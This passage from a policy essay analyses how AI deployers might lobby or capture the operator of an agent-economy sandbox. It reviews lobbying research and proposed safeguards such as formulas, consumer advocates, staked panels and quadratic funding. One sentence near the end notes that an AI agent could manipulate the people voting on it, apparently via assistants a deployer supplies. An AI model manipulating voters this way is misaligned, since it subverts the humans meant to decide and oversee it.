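The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argued that the positions of a small top tier of interest groups influence which policies governments adopt, while total spending on each side cancels out. The three large deployers would presumably belong to such a tier.

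### How lobbying can do little and still pay

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to measure both how lobbying affects policy and the financial return to those who lobby. The study covered 538 energy policies that members of the US Congress introduced in 2007 and 2008, 45 of which became law. Kang counted policies rather than bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For instance, a tax credit for solar energy failed in an energy bill but became law as part of the bank bailout.

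US lobbying reports give each firm's total spending but not how much it spent on each policy. Kang therefore built a model with four players, representing coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewable energy. Each player spends on a policy until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of expected benefit. Kang then estimated the policy values and lobbying effects that best fit the actual spending and outcomes.

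On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, but its expected benefit exceeded its cost by 137% to 152%.

Both results can be true because so much money was at stake. The coal group spent an average of about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth about $802 million to it. At those averages, the spending pays for itself if it changes the outcome once in about 2,750 attempts, or 0.036% of the time. Lobbying can therefore be worthwhile for a firm even when its effect is too small for anyone watching Congress to notice.

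These returns are less certain than they look, because Kang had to infer what each policy was worth from how the groups behaved. The model assumes that groups spend sensibly, so it would overestimate how much a group that lobbied out of habit had at stake. The estimates are broadly consistent with planned government spending, which Kang could see for 27 policies and which averaged $736 million. Most of these policies supported renewable energy, and the model's estimate for a policy aimed directly at that industry was $770 million.

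Kang also found that lobbying against a policy worked much better than lobbying for one. The table applies these estimates to the running example, assuming a sandbox operator responds to lobbying as Congress does. The largest deployer would save 1.5% of V a year if the fee fell by five points, and lose the same amount if it rose by five.

| Spending | Most it could add to the chance of a fee cut | V at which this pays within a year | Most it could take off the chance of a fee rise | V at which this pays within a year |
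|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $1.3 billion | 0.12 points | $56 million |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $26 billion | 0.40 points | $1.1 billion |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | $400 billion | 1.19 points | $17 billion |

By comparison, the running example's $2 million campaign, which is certain to succeed, pays for itself at $133 million. If an operator were as hard to persuade as Congress, an expensive campaign for a lower fee would make no sense until the sandbox was enormous, but small efforts would make sense much sooner, especially to stop the fee from rising. The thresholds would be a tenth as high if the new fee lasted ten years, and an operator with a small board is probably easier to persuade than Congress. Still, large deployers would probably begin with cheap, routine opposition to stricter rules, long before any of them paid for a big campaign to loosen existing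 ones.

The opponents' advantage is uncertain. Kang notes that it may disappear under a different equation for the effect of lobbying, and the estimate for $3 million of opposition is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. But a separate analysis of the climate bill that Congress considered in 2009 also found that lobbying by firms that expected to lose money was more effective, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

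Kang's method would also miss cases where a firm persuaded Congress never to introduce a proposal, because it takes the list of policies as given.

### Lobbying and tax rates

A firm's tax bill measures its gains from lobbying more directly. Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, found that, among all US firms with public accounts, those that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a lower share of their profits in tax the next. For the average firm that lobbied, a 1% increase in spending was associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

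This effect is surprisingly large. If it held for bigger increases, a firm that raised its lobbying budget by 20% would cut its tax rate by 10 to 32 points, so the estimate can apply only to small changes. The Sunlight Foundation's *Lobby more, pay less in taxes* (2012) found a much smaller effect among 200 companies, whose tax rate fell by about 0.07 points for each extra $1 million they spent on lobbying over three years. For a firm that spends $1 million on lobbying, an extra $10,000 would lower its tax rate by at least half a point on the first estimate and by less than a thousandth of a point on the second.

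The estimates are too far apart for either to be a safe guide to what a deployer would gain from lobbying. The link between lobbying and lower taxes may not be causal, because a company that already has valuable tax breaks has more reason to lobby to keep them. But the smaller estimate shows how the gain depends on a firm's size. Cutting the tax rate by 0.07 percentage points saves $700,000 a year on taxable profits of $1 billion, so $1 million of lobbying would pay for itself within a year only for a firm with taxable profits above about $1.4 billion.

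*Lobbying and Taxes* reports in its summary that the cost to the government appeared modest. In a sandbox, a few firms could likewise win exemptions that are valuable to them but small compared with the whole reserve. An operator might then see little reason to object to any one exemption.

### When scattered interests win

Trumbull, in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), disputes the idea that scattered groups usually lose. Trumbull studied cases in consumer protection, retail, credit, medicines and farming across several countries, and concluded that weak interests win quite often. Trumbull argues that their main difficulty is convincing legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's, and that organising matters less. They do this by allying with regulators, or even with part of an industry, around an aim most people accept, such as protection from harm or wider access to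 a product. Trumbull argues that this is why industry has had less power over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States than people commonly think.

Trumbull's cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often such coalitions win. But they are consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' findings on mixed alliances. When business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, it won on nine issues and lost on seven. It did better against unions, winning nine times out of 11.

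In a sandbox, outsiders would have a strong claim to sympathy because they bear losses from a market they never joined. They might also find allies. An insurer that covers some of their losses would want a large reserve, and a deployer might too if its rival was asking for an exemption. But the alliance would protect outsiders only while its members' interests aligned. For example, the second-largest deployer might oppose an exemption for the largest, then support a lower fee for everyone.

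### Does it matter whether a sandbox starts strict or loose?

If existing rules tend to survive, the initial rules matter a great deal. Suppose one sandbox opens with a 10% withdrawal fee and another, otherwise identical, opens with 5%. In the first, deployers have to persuade the operator to lower the fee, and could spend years trying. In the second, deployers already have the fee they want, and the outsiders have to persuade the operator to raise it, though they would find it much harder to organise than deployers would.

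Starting with strict rules is safer for outsiders, but the rules can still loosen suddenly. Of the 40 policies that changed in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, 27 changed significantly. A 10% fee might survive several lobbying campaigns and then fall to 5% in a single decision, so a long period without concessions is weak evidence that the next campaign will fail.

The bias towards existing rules may also be weaker in a sandbox than in Congress. A US bill has to pass committees, two chambers and the president, and its opponents need to stop it only once. A company that runs a sandbox could change its fee in an afternoon, and Compound's token holders approved the Golden Boys' proposal within days. The advantage of starting with strict rules therefore depends on how many people have to agree before the operator can relax one, and on whether the operator can make an exception for one firm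 without asking them.

Growth can change the effect of a fixed rule. If the operator caps total withdrawals at $100 million a month, the cap becomes stricter as V rises, and deployers will push harder to lift it. If the operator fixes the reserve at $50 million, outsiders lose protection each year as V rises, and deployers only need to keep the operator from reconsidering the amount. A fee or reserve set as a percentage of V avoids both problems, at least while outside losses grow in proportion to V.

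Governments can also drop existing rules that become visibly expensive. In an essay that Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues published in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, Peltzman recalls working on the White House staff in 1970 and 1971, when officials planned to bring more competition into trucking and the railways. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railways and the businesses that shipped goods, which stood to gain, did little to support it. The Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, called a meeting to explain that members of Congress were frightened of the truckers, and the White House dropped the plan. Ford later became president and made the same reform a priority in 1975. Within five years, Congress had enacted everything in the original plan.

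By then inflation was high, and the government was paying billions of dollars to keep a bankrupt railway running. Peltzman argues that these costs made the old rules impossible to defend. Similarly, an operator that started with a loose withdrawal rule might be able to tighten it after a failure inside the sandbox caused large losses outside, though too late for the people who had already lost money.

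Lobbyists also do better when the people in charge support them. In Baumgartner and colleagues' statistical model, an existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years if the president's administration was not trying to change it, and a 29% chance if the administration was. The head of an operator might have just as much influence over a withdrawal rule, which could help outsiders or deployers, depending on who held the job.

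### What would prove capture?

A firm can get its way without having captured anyone. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a standard for identifying capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A person alleging capture should identify the public interest that the policy was supposed to serve, then show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. For a sandbox, the operator's mandate would take the place of the public interest.

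Most of the evidence on lobbying does not show whether the resulting policies were good for the public. Stigler showed that truck limits varied with the interests of farmers and railways, but did not establish which limits would have been best for the public. Kang documented a great deal of lobbying by the energy industry, but did not judge whether the policies were good. A solar subsidy, for example, might help both the public and the firms that asked for it.

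The standard is also hard to apply when an industry prevents a change. The money market fund industry openly campaigned against the SEC's plan in 2012, and the public interest in preventing runs was clear. But the rules did not change, so no policy moved away from that interest. A regulator that learns of a danger and does nothing does seem to have departed from its mandate, but proving this requires showing what it would have done without the lobbying, which is much harder than comparing an old rule with a new one.

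### Have AI firms captured their regulators?

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues made the most detailed recent attempt to map the AI industry's influence over regulation. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, paying for research and hiring former officials, and then looked for them in 100 news articles. Many of the mechanisms match the channels that policy experts described to Wei and colleagues.

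Team members had already collected 25 of the 100 articles in a discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles. In 49 articles they also found arguments justifying the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

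These numbers depend heavily on which articles the team read and how they classified them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article. Before they compared notes, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

The list is also broader than most definitions of capture. It includes exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws. Breaches or disputed readings of the law were among the most common findings. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm, but most definitions wouldn't count this as capture because the company has not changed the law or won over the people who enforce it.

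By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Birhane and colleagues provide good evidence that AI firms act to influence regulation, but much less evidence that the firms succeed. They acknowledge that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected any rule, but still conclude that policymakers should treat capture by the AI industry as an emergency. Their evidence may justify an investigation, but it does not establish how much capture has occurred.

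One example that Birhane and colleagues mention comes closer to meeting the standard. The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act includes protecting fundamental rights, so outsiders can judge decisions against it. Companies helped to draft a code of practice under the Act for general-purpose AI, and Birhane and colleagues cite a commentary which reports that successive drafts became weaker until the protections for human rights were optional. If the commentary is right, the code moved away from the Act's purpose while companies were helping to write it. Showing that companies caused the shift would require comparing their requests with the changes between drafts and ruling out other explanations. European officials were also worried about falling behind the United States and China, and might have weakened the code without any pressure from companies.

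Election spending is even harder to interpret. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They also report that backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged tens of millions of dollars in 2025 to promote industry-friendly policies. The Trump administration later issued an executive order against state AI laws.

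People in the industry certainly made the donations, and the stated purpose of the 2025 pledges leaves little doubt about intent. But Musk has many business and political interests besides AI, and the administration may have opposed state AI laws anyway. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that groups often give money to politicians who already agree with them. The effect of donations is equally hard to judge in the midterm elections of November 2026. If a candidate backed by AI money won a seat and then voted against regulation, the donation might have changed the vote, helped elect someone who would have voted that way regardless, or made no difference.

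If some AI companies donated to candidates who favoured stricter rules and others donated to their opponents, the donations might largely cancel out, as spending did on many of the issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied. But the companies could still agree on matters that neither side campaigned about. For example, two deployers might support opposing candidates over AI safety but both want a lower withdrawal fee.

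## Which arrangements keep an operator independent?

The simplest protection is to give the operator fewer decisions to make. The sandbox's founders could write a formula for the withdrawal fee into its charter. For example, the fee could be 125% of average outside losses over the past three years, with both measured as a share of withdrawals. If losses average 8%, the fee is 10%. If better monitoring brings that average down to 4%, the fee drops to 5% without anyone lobbying for it. Lobbyists have little reason to offer gifts or jobs to staff who cannot change the fee.

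Lobbying would then move to the formula's inputs, because somebody has to decide which losses count. With V at $1 billion, each percentage point of losses that deployers kept out of the count would lower the fee by 1.25 points and save them $12.5 million a year. The largest deployer would save $3.75 million of that, more than the cost of a $2 million campaign over a definition that few outsiders will read. So the formula works only if somebody independent of the deployers measures the losses.

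Baxi proposes sorting agents into tiers by their test results, and identifies a different risk in each method of setting the pass marks. If a central authority sets them, powerful participants may capture it and use it to entrench themselves. If stakeholders vote, a coordinated group may lower the marks. If an algorithm sets the marks from all agents' scores, participants may manipulate the population of agents. For instance, a deployer could register thousands of weak agents to lower a pass mark based on the median score.

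Baxi also offers a theorem that an agent economy's average safety, with more weight given to agents with more exposure to penalties, never falls as the economy grows. The theorem holds under any of the three methods as long as the pass marks never go down. It therefore assumes that the operator won't lower its standards under pressure, which is what a safeguard against lobbying has to ensure. Established deployers could also capture the operator without violating this assumption, by asking for higher pass marks that newcomers cannot meet.

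The proof also has a gap. Newcomers can lower the average, which Baxi rules out because their own contribution to it is never negative. If agents that score 0.9 have $100 million of exposure and newcomers that score 0.5 bring another $100 million, the average falls to 0.7 with every pass mark unchanged.

### Slowing the operator down

A charter can also require the operator to publish every loosening before it takes effect. If the wait is six months, the largest deployer loses $7.5 million of savings, which is a weak deterrent when the cut is permanent. The delay is more useful for giving opponents time to find out. Compound's other holders needed only two days to force the Golden Boys to settle, but outsiders would need months because they don't watch the operator as closely.

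A supermajority raises the number of people a deployer has to win over, but on a board of seven, requiring five votes instead of four adds only one person. It can also help the deployer, because if tightening the rule takes five votes too, three allies on the board can block every new protection. It makes sense to let the board tighten rules with fewer votes and less notice than it needs to loosen them. Shorter notice helps because, as with the money market funds, investors who see a restriction coming may leave before it takes effect.

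An operator that can raise the fee overnight can also exploit deployers that have already put money into the economy, so some will stay away. A right to appeal against sudden changes would reassure them, but they could also use it to fight justified ones.

### When the strict rule is the mistake

Suppose new monitoring has made half the reserve nearly unnecessary, so halving the fee would cost outsiders only 1% of V. If V is $1 billion, keeping the old fee costs deployers $50 million a year and saves outsiders $10 million, a net loss of $40 million. The harmful proposal in the running example causes a net loss of $10 million a year. If everyone's gains and losses count equally, a ban on all loosening is therefore worthwhile only when more than four in five proposals are of the harmful kind.

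An operator with a duty only to outsiders would still prefer the ban, but even outsiders can lose from a rule that is far too strict, because deployers may move to another gate with a lower fee and a smaller reserve. Baxi concedes that pass marks set too high restrict economic activity, and that the right level probably varies by field and may need to adapt. These concessions are hard to reconcile with a rule that marks can only rise.

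Concessions that expire seem a better compromise. If a fee cut lapses after a year, deployers have to argue for it again with new evidence, and protection returns unless the operator renews the cut. Expiry also makes each lobbying campaign less valuable. The largest deployer starts lobbying for a one-year cut when V reaches $133 million. A ten-year cut would be worth ten times as much, so the threshold would fall to about $13 million. However, expiry makes it harder for deployers to plan, and a yearly deadline gives them a reason to keep a permanent lobby. India's zones asked for a longer concession about a week after getting one for a year.

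### A paid advocate for outsiders

None of these rules gives outsiders a voice. They won't hire a lobbyist themselves, so somebody has to hire one for them.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in a 1991 article, *Tripartism*, that conditions that help officials and firms cooperate often encourage capture and corruption too. The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, rotate staff and give one agency several industries to oversee, but these hinder cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups power in the process instead. An operator could likewise keep talking to deployers, with such a group present to object to a bad bargain. Those talks are worth preserving because industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm (Reiss 2012), though Reiss adds that when such closeness serves the public is an empirical question.

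The best evidence comes from American electricity regulation. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates, separate from the commissions that decide how much utilities may earn. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) studied 1,349 rate reviews from 1980 to 2007. Commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns on equity 0.45 percentage points lower on average. That reduced the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%.

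States tended to create advocates when fuel costs had risen steeply and Democrats held a precarious majority, and such states might have been tougher on utilities anyway. To account for this, Fremeth and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between states and used a statistical technique meant to separate the advocate's effect from whatever led the state to appoint one. The result is fairly credible, though it concerns one industry in one country.

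Advocates have no vote on the commission, so they can influence its decisions only by supplying information. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, asked for a return of 11%. The state's advocate hired an expert who used another valuation method to argue for much less. The commission's own staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission settled on 10.045%. Commissioners cannot simply ignore such evidence, because courts may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the record.

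An advocate in a sandbox would therefore need access to what deployers tell the operator, a right to have the operator answer its arguments, and somewhere to appeal. It would mainly counter the deployers' advantage in information. It would achieve much less against a vote of token holders, who don't have to give reasons.

In 2009, the average advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a modest budget of $1 million to $2 million. At $2 million a year, an office in the running example would take 2% of the fee revenue when V is $1 billion. Halving the fee would cost outsiders $60 million, so the office is worth its cost to them if it lowers the chance of the cut by at least 3.3 percentage points. Counting deployers' savings reduces the net harm to $10 million, so the office would then have to lower the chance of the cut by at least 20 points.

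However, American advocates rarely persuaded a commission to open a review, because they first had to prove that a utility was earning too much. If outsiders' losses were rising in a sandbox, an advocate with the same powers could do little unless a deployer asked for something. Advocates also favoured households, whose rates fell relative to those of businesses. An advocate for outsiders could likewise favour some over others, because outsiders would be just as mixed a group.

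Deployers can also lobby over the advocate. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtle and varied interest groups' influence can be. A large deployer might press for a timid advocate or a smaller budget, or hire away the office's best analysts. Governors appoint the advocate in 15 of the 33 states and attorneys general in seven, so the choice is at least made outside the commission. Fremeth and colleagues know of no state that has abolished its advocate.

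### Divided powers

Capture is harder when a deployer must win over several bodies. When the SEC dropped its plan for money market funds, the Financial Stability Oversight Council took up the matter under its own mandate. Some recent designs for agent economies build this division of authority into software.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose three branches. Agents write the rules for particular tasks, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes and penalise the owners of agents that misbehave. Only people can amend the most basic rules, through a body called the Override Panel. A withdrawal rule would presumably be one of these, so a deployer that wanted to loosen it would try to influence the panel.

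To keep the panel independent, the design requires at least five members, preferably seven, and each puts up a stake. Nobody connected with a participating agent can take part. No member may be the sole approver of more than two similar decisions in a row, and a two-thirds vote can take away a member's stake. Ruan and Zhang calculate the minimum price of bribing the panel as two-thirds of the members, rounded up, multiplied by each member's stake. If the stakes add up to the full value of the disputed project, that price is between 67% and 80% of the project's value.

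Stakes give less protection against bribery than they appear to. On a panel of seven, five members must vote to confiscate a member's stake, so a deployer that has bribed three of them can protect all three. Ruan and Zhang also describe a watchdog, but it would have to be independent too. The stakes would also have to be large. For five bribes to cost as much as the $15 million a year that the largest deployer would save from an exemption, each member would have to put up $3 million, which few people without ties to the industry could afford. A member who hopes for a job with a deployer next year may also favor it without being bribed.

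Ruan and Zhang assume that enough adjudicators act in good faith, and accept that otherwise the process becomes a rubber stamp. This leaves open who governs the adjudicators. Ruan (2026) goes further in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, claiming that putting the overseers and the overseen in separate institutions prevents capture by design. But a separate overseer may still depend on deployers for data and recruits.

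Choosing approvers at random helps protect individual withdrawals, because a deployer might otherwise cultivate the one official who approves them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, compares two ways of approving a payment. If an interested party picks a single evaluator who has posted no bond, a bribe need only match what that evaluator expects to earn from future work, however large the payment is. The alternative is a randomly selected committee whose members have each posted a bond b. If a false approval takes t votes, and each dishonest voter has at least a probability q of losing the bond, the bribes must total at least t × q × b. With five votes, bonds of $1 million and a 50% chance of losing them, the bribes must total at least $2.5 million. The operator would have to raise the bonds as withdrawals grew.

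### Can breadth of support outweigh wealth?

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) addresses the influence of wealth more directly. In its model, people decide each period whether an AI agent may run and how much computing power it gets. Supporters and opponents contribute money. For each side, the system adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 each count for (5 × 2)², or 100, while one opponent who gives 36 counts for 36. The agent runs if it passes an outside safety check and its support both reaches a fixed minimum and exceeds opposition by a set margin. Starting an agent may take a larger margin than keeping it running.

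The same arithmetic would change a contest over the withdrawal fee. If the three large deployers contributed the full $30 million they would save in a year, about 1,700 outsiders could match their influence by giving $30 each, or $51,000 in total. Small deployers would side with the large ones, but outsiders outnumber small deployers 50 to 1.

The fixed minimum that Chandra and colleagues present as a quorum that prevents capture is a total amount of money, not a number of contributors. One contributor's $15 million counts in full, so a rich deployer could meet a low minimum alone. The minimum would have to exceed about $86 million to prevent the three large deployers from meeting it together.

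The scheme also depends on each contributor being a separate person who gives their own money. If the largest deployer split its $15 million equally among 1,000 employees to contribute, it would take about 22,000 outsiders to match them instead of about 700. An identity check would not catch this, because all 1,000 would be real people. Chandra and colleagues leave fake identities and collusion to other systems.

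In Chandra and colleagues' main theorem, breadth of support, weighted by how much people care, decides the outcome. The theorem assumes that everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain or lose. It also considers only outcomes that no group of opponents could overturn by acting together, which assumes the cooperation that Olson thought large groups would fail to achieve. Refunds with a bonus when the agent is refused would make objecting cheaper, but somebody still has to notice the proposal. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it, and a deployer that supplies outsiders with their AI assistants would be well placed to attempt this manipulation.

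| | What they prove or derive | What they take for granted | Tests of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxi | A ceiling on each agent's exposure; the theorem on average safety has a gap | Pass marks never fall | None |
| Ruan and Zhang | A minimum price for bribing the panel | Enough adjudicators act in good faith | Pilots with five agents; no results yet from the main experiments |
| Chandra and colleagues | Broad support can beat concentrated wealth | Contributors are distinct people, and opponents can act together | None |

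The main AgentCity experiments will simulate the human adjudicators with fixed decision rules, so even good results would not show that real people could resist a large deployer.

### Licensed private regulators

Another approach is to make regulators compete. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a market in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, which turns the outcomes into technical requirements and enforces them. The government checks the results and can revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short. For a sandbox, the government might require that uncovered outside losses stay below 1% of V, and let the licensed regulators set the fees, caps and delays.

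Private regulators would mainly address the operator's lack of expertise, since they could raise capital and pay for specialists. They would also be tempted to be lenient, because they earn their money from the companies they regulate. Hadfield answers that a regulator can lose its whole business if its clients miss the government's targets, and concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators and may be less likely. This conclusion rests on reasoning, and nobody has yet measured how likely capture is.

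The nearest existing body is FINRA, a private organisation that makes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. But FINRA has no competitors, so it offers little evidence about the effects of competition. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a competitive version, but assumes an outside government powerful enough to make every company use a regulator. Such a model can be used to study which incentives work, but not whether a government under pressure would keep them in place.

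Capture could easily move up a level, to whoever sets the 1% target. Deployers would lobby over the target or over what counts as a loss, and the licensed regulators might join them because a looser target is cheaper to meet. There would be perhaps five or ten regulators, few enough to organise. But a regulator that had invested in better monitoring would want a strict target that its rivals could not meet, and each regulator would have a reason to report the others for cheating.

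Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discuss these risks in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They point to two cases in which a government relied on others to do the checking and did not oversee them properly. Credit rating agencies had no formal government supervision before the 2008 financial crisis and were shielded from liability for their errors. The US aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

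They also warn that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when there are only two or three companies to regulate, and the running example is close to that. A regulator that lost the largest deployer would lose 30% of the market. The government could limit each regulator to, say, 25% of V, but then none could take the largest deployer as a client. Revoking a licence would also be awkward, because nearly a third of the sandbox might need a new regulator at short notice.

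### Disclosure and equal terms

Private exemptions are easier to maintain when they are secret, as Google's deals with publishers were until Epic sued. The operator could publish its staff's meetings with deployers and every withdrawal it allowed on easier terms than the published rule. It should also publish approval times by firm. If the largest deployer's requests took two hours and everyone else's took two days, its rivals would soon question the difference.

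Disclosure depends on people reading it, and the most likely readers are rival deployers. If they see that a competitor received an exemption, they may demand the same one, which outsiders would like even less. Deployers may also tell the operator less if they expect it to be published. Publishing after a short delay and leaving out trade secrets would reduce that problem. A disclosure register would still miss firms that get what they want without asking.

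An equal-terms rule goes further by giving the same treatment to every deployer that meets the same published conditions. Deployers can then free-ride on each other's lobbying again, and the price of a favour rises. With V at $1 billion, an operator that gave welfare a weight of 3 in its bargaining would still sell the largest deployer an exemption, but the three large deployers could not profitably buy a general cut from it.

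This arrangement has two drawbacks. If firms can no longer seek exemptions, they may spend their money lobbying for a general cut instead, which would cost each outsider $30 rather than $9. The published conditions can also conceal a favour to one firm. For example, a lower fee might be offered to any deployer with at least $250 million inside the sandbox when only one firm has that much.

### Caps on votes and on size

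If deployers vote on the rules, the charter could cap each firm at 5% of the original votes. The three large deployers would then hold 27% of the counted votes, down from 60%. The cap would not stop a general fee cut, because small deployers want one too. It might stop an exemption for the largest deployer, but only if it covered every vote a firm controls, including rented ones. At the Arbitrum price, the cap would raise the cost of renting enough votes by only about $40,000, from $310,000 to $350,000.

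A limit on one deployer's share of V protects the operator more, because a firm's size gives it both a reason to lobby and the ability to threaten to leave. A deployer with a share s of V saves 5% of sV when the fee falls by five points, so a $2 million campaign pays for itself within a year once sV exceeds $40 million. With the moving costs assumed earlier, leaving pays once sV exceeds $250 million.

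| Largest share a deployer holds | V at which it would pay for a campaign alone | V at which it could credibly threaten to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no limit) | $133 million | $833 million |
| 10% | $400 million | $2.5 billion |
| 5% | $800 million | $5 billion |
| 1% | $4 billion | $25 billion |

The limit is less effective against firms that lobby together. If large deployers still held 60% of V between them, they would gain from a shared campaign once V passed $67 million, whatever the limit. But at least six firms would have to agree on how to divide the cost under a 10% limit, and at least sixty under a 1% limit. Six might manage it, but sixty would begin to resemble the large groups that Olson expected to fail. The limit works better against private exemptions, because a firm seeking one has nobody to share the cost with.

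If V keeps growing, any fixed percentage limit only delays the first solo campaign. If V doubled every year, a 10% limit would delay it by about 19 months and a 5% limit by about 31. The limit also has to be low enough to have an effect. Ruan and Zhang cap the share of tasks that a single producer can win, but their default cap is about 63%, more than twice the largest deployer's share of V in the running example. Ruan suggests progressive taxes on monopoly, which would let a firm keep growing but charge it for doing so.

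Enforcing a limit requires knowing which companies share an owner, since a deployer could split itself into ten companies that each hold 3%. Tomašev and colleagues propose a central register of agents' owners, which would help if it traced companies to their parents. A strict limit may also stop the best-run deployer from expanding while worse ones take its customers. A deployer at its limit can still grow by sending new agents to another venue, where the reserve may be smaller or may not exist.
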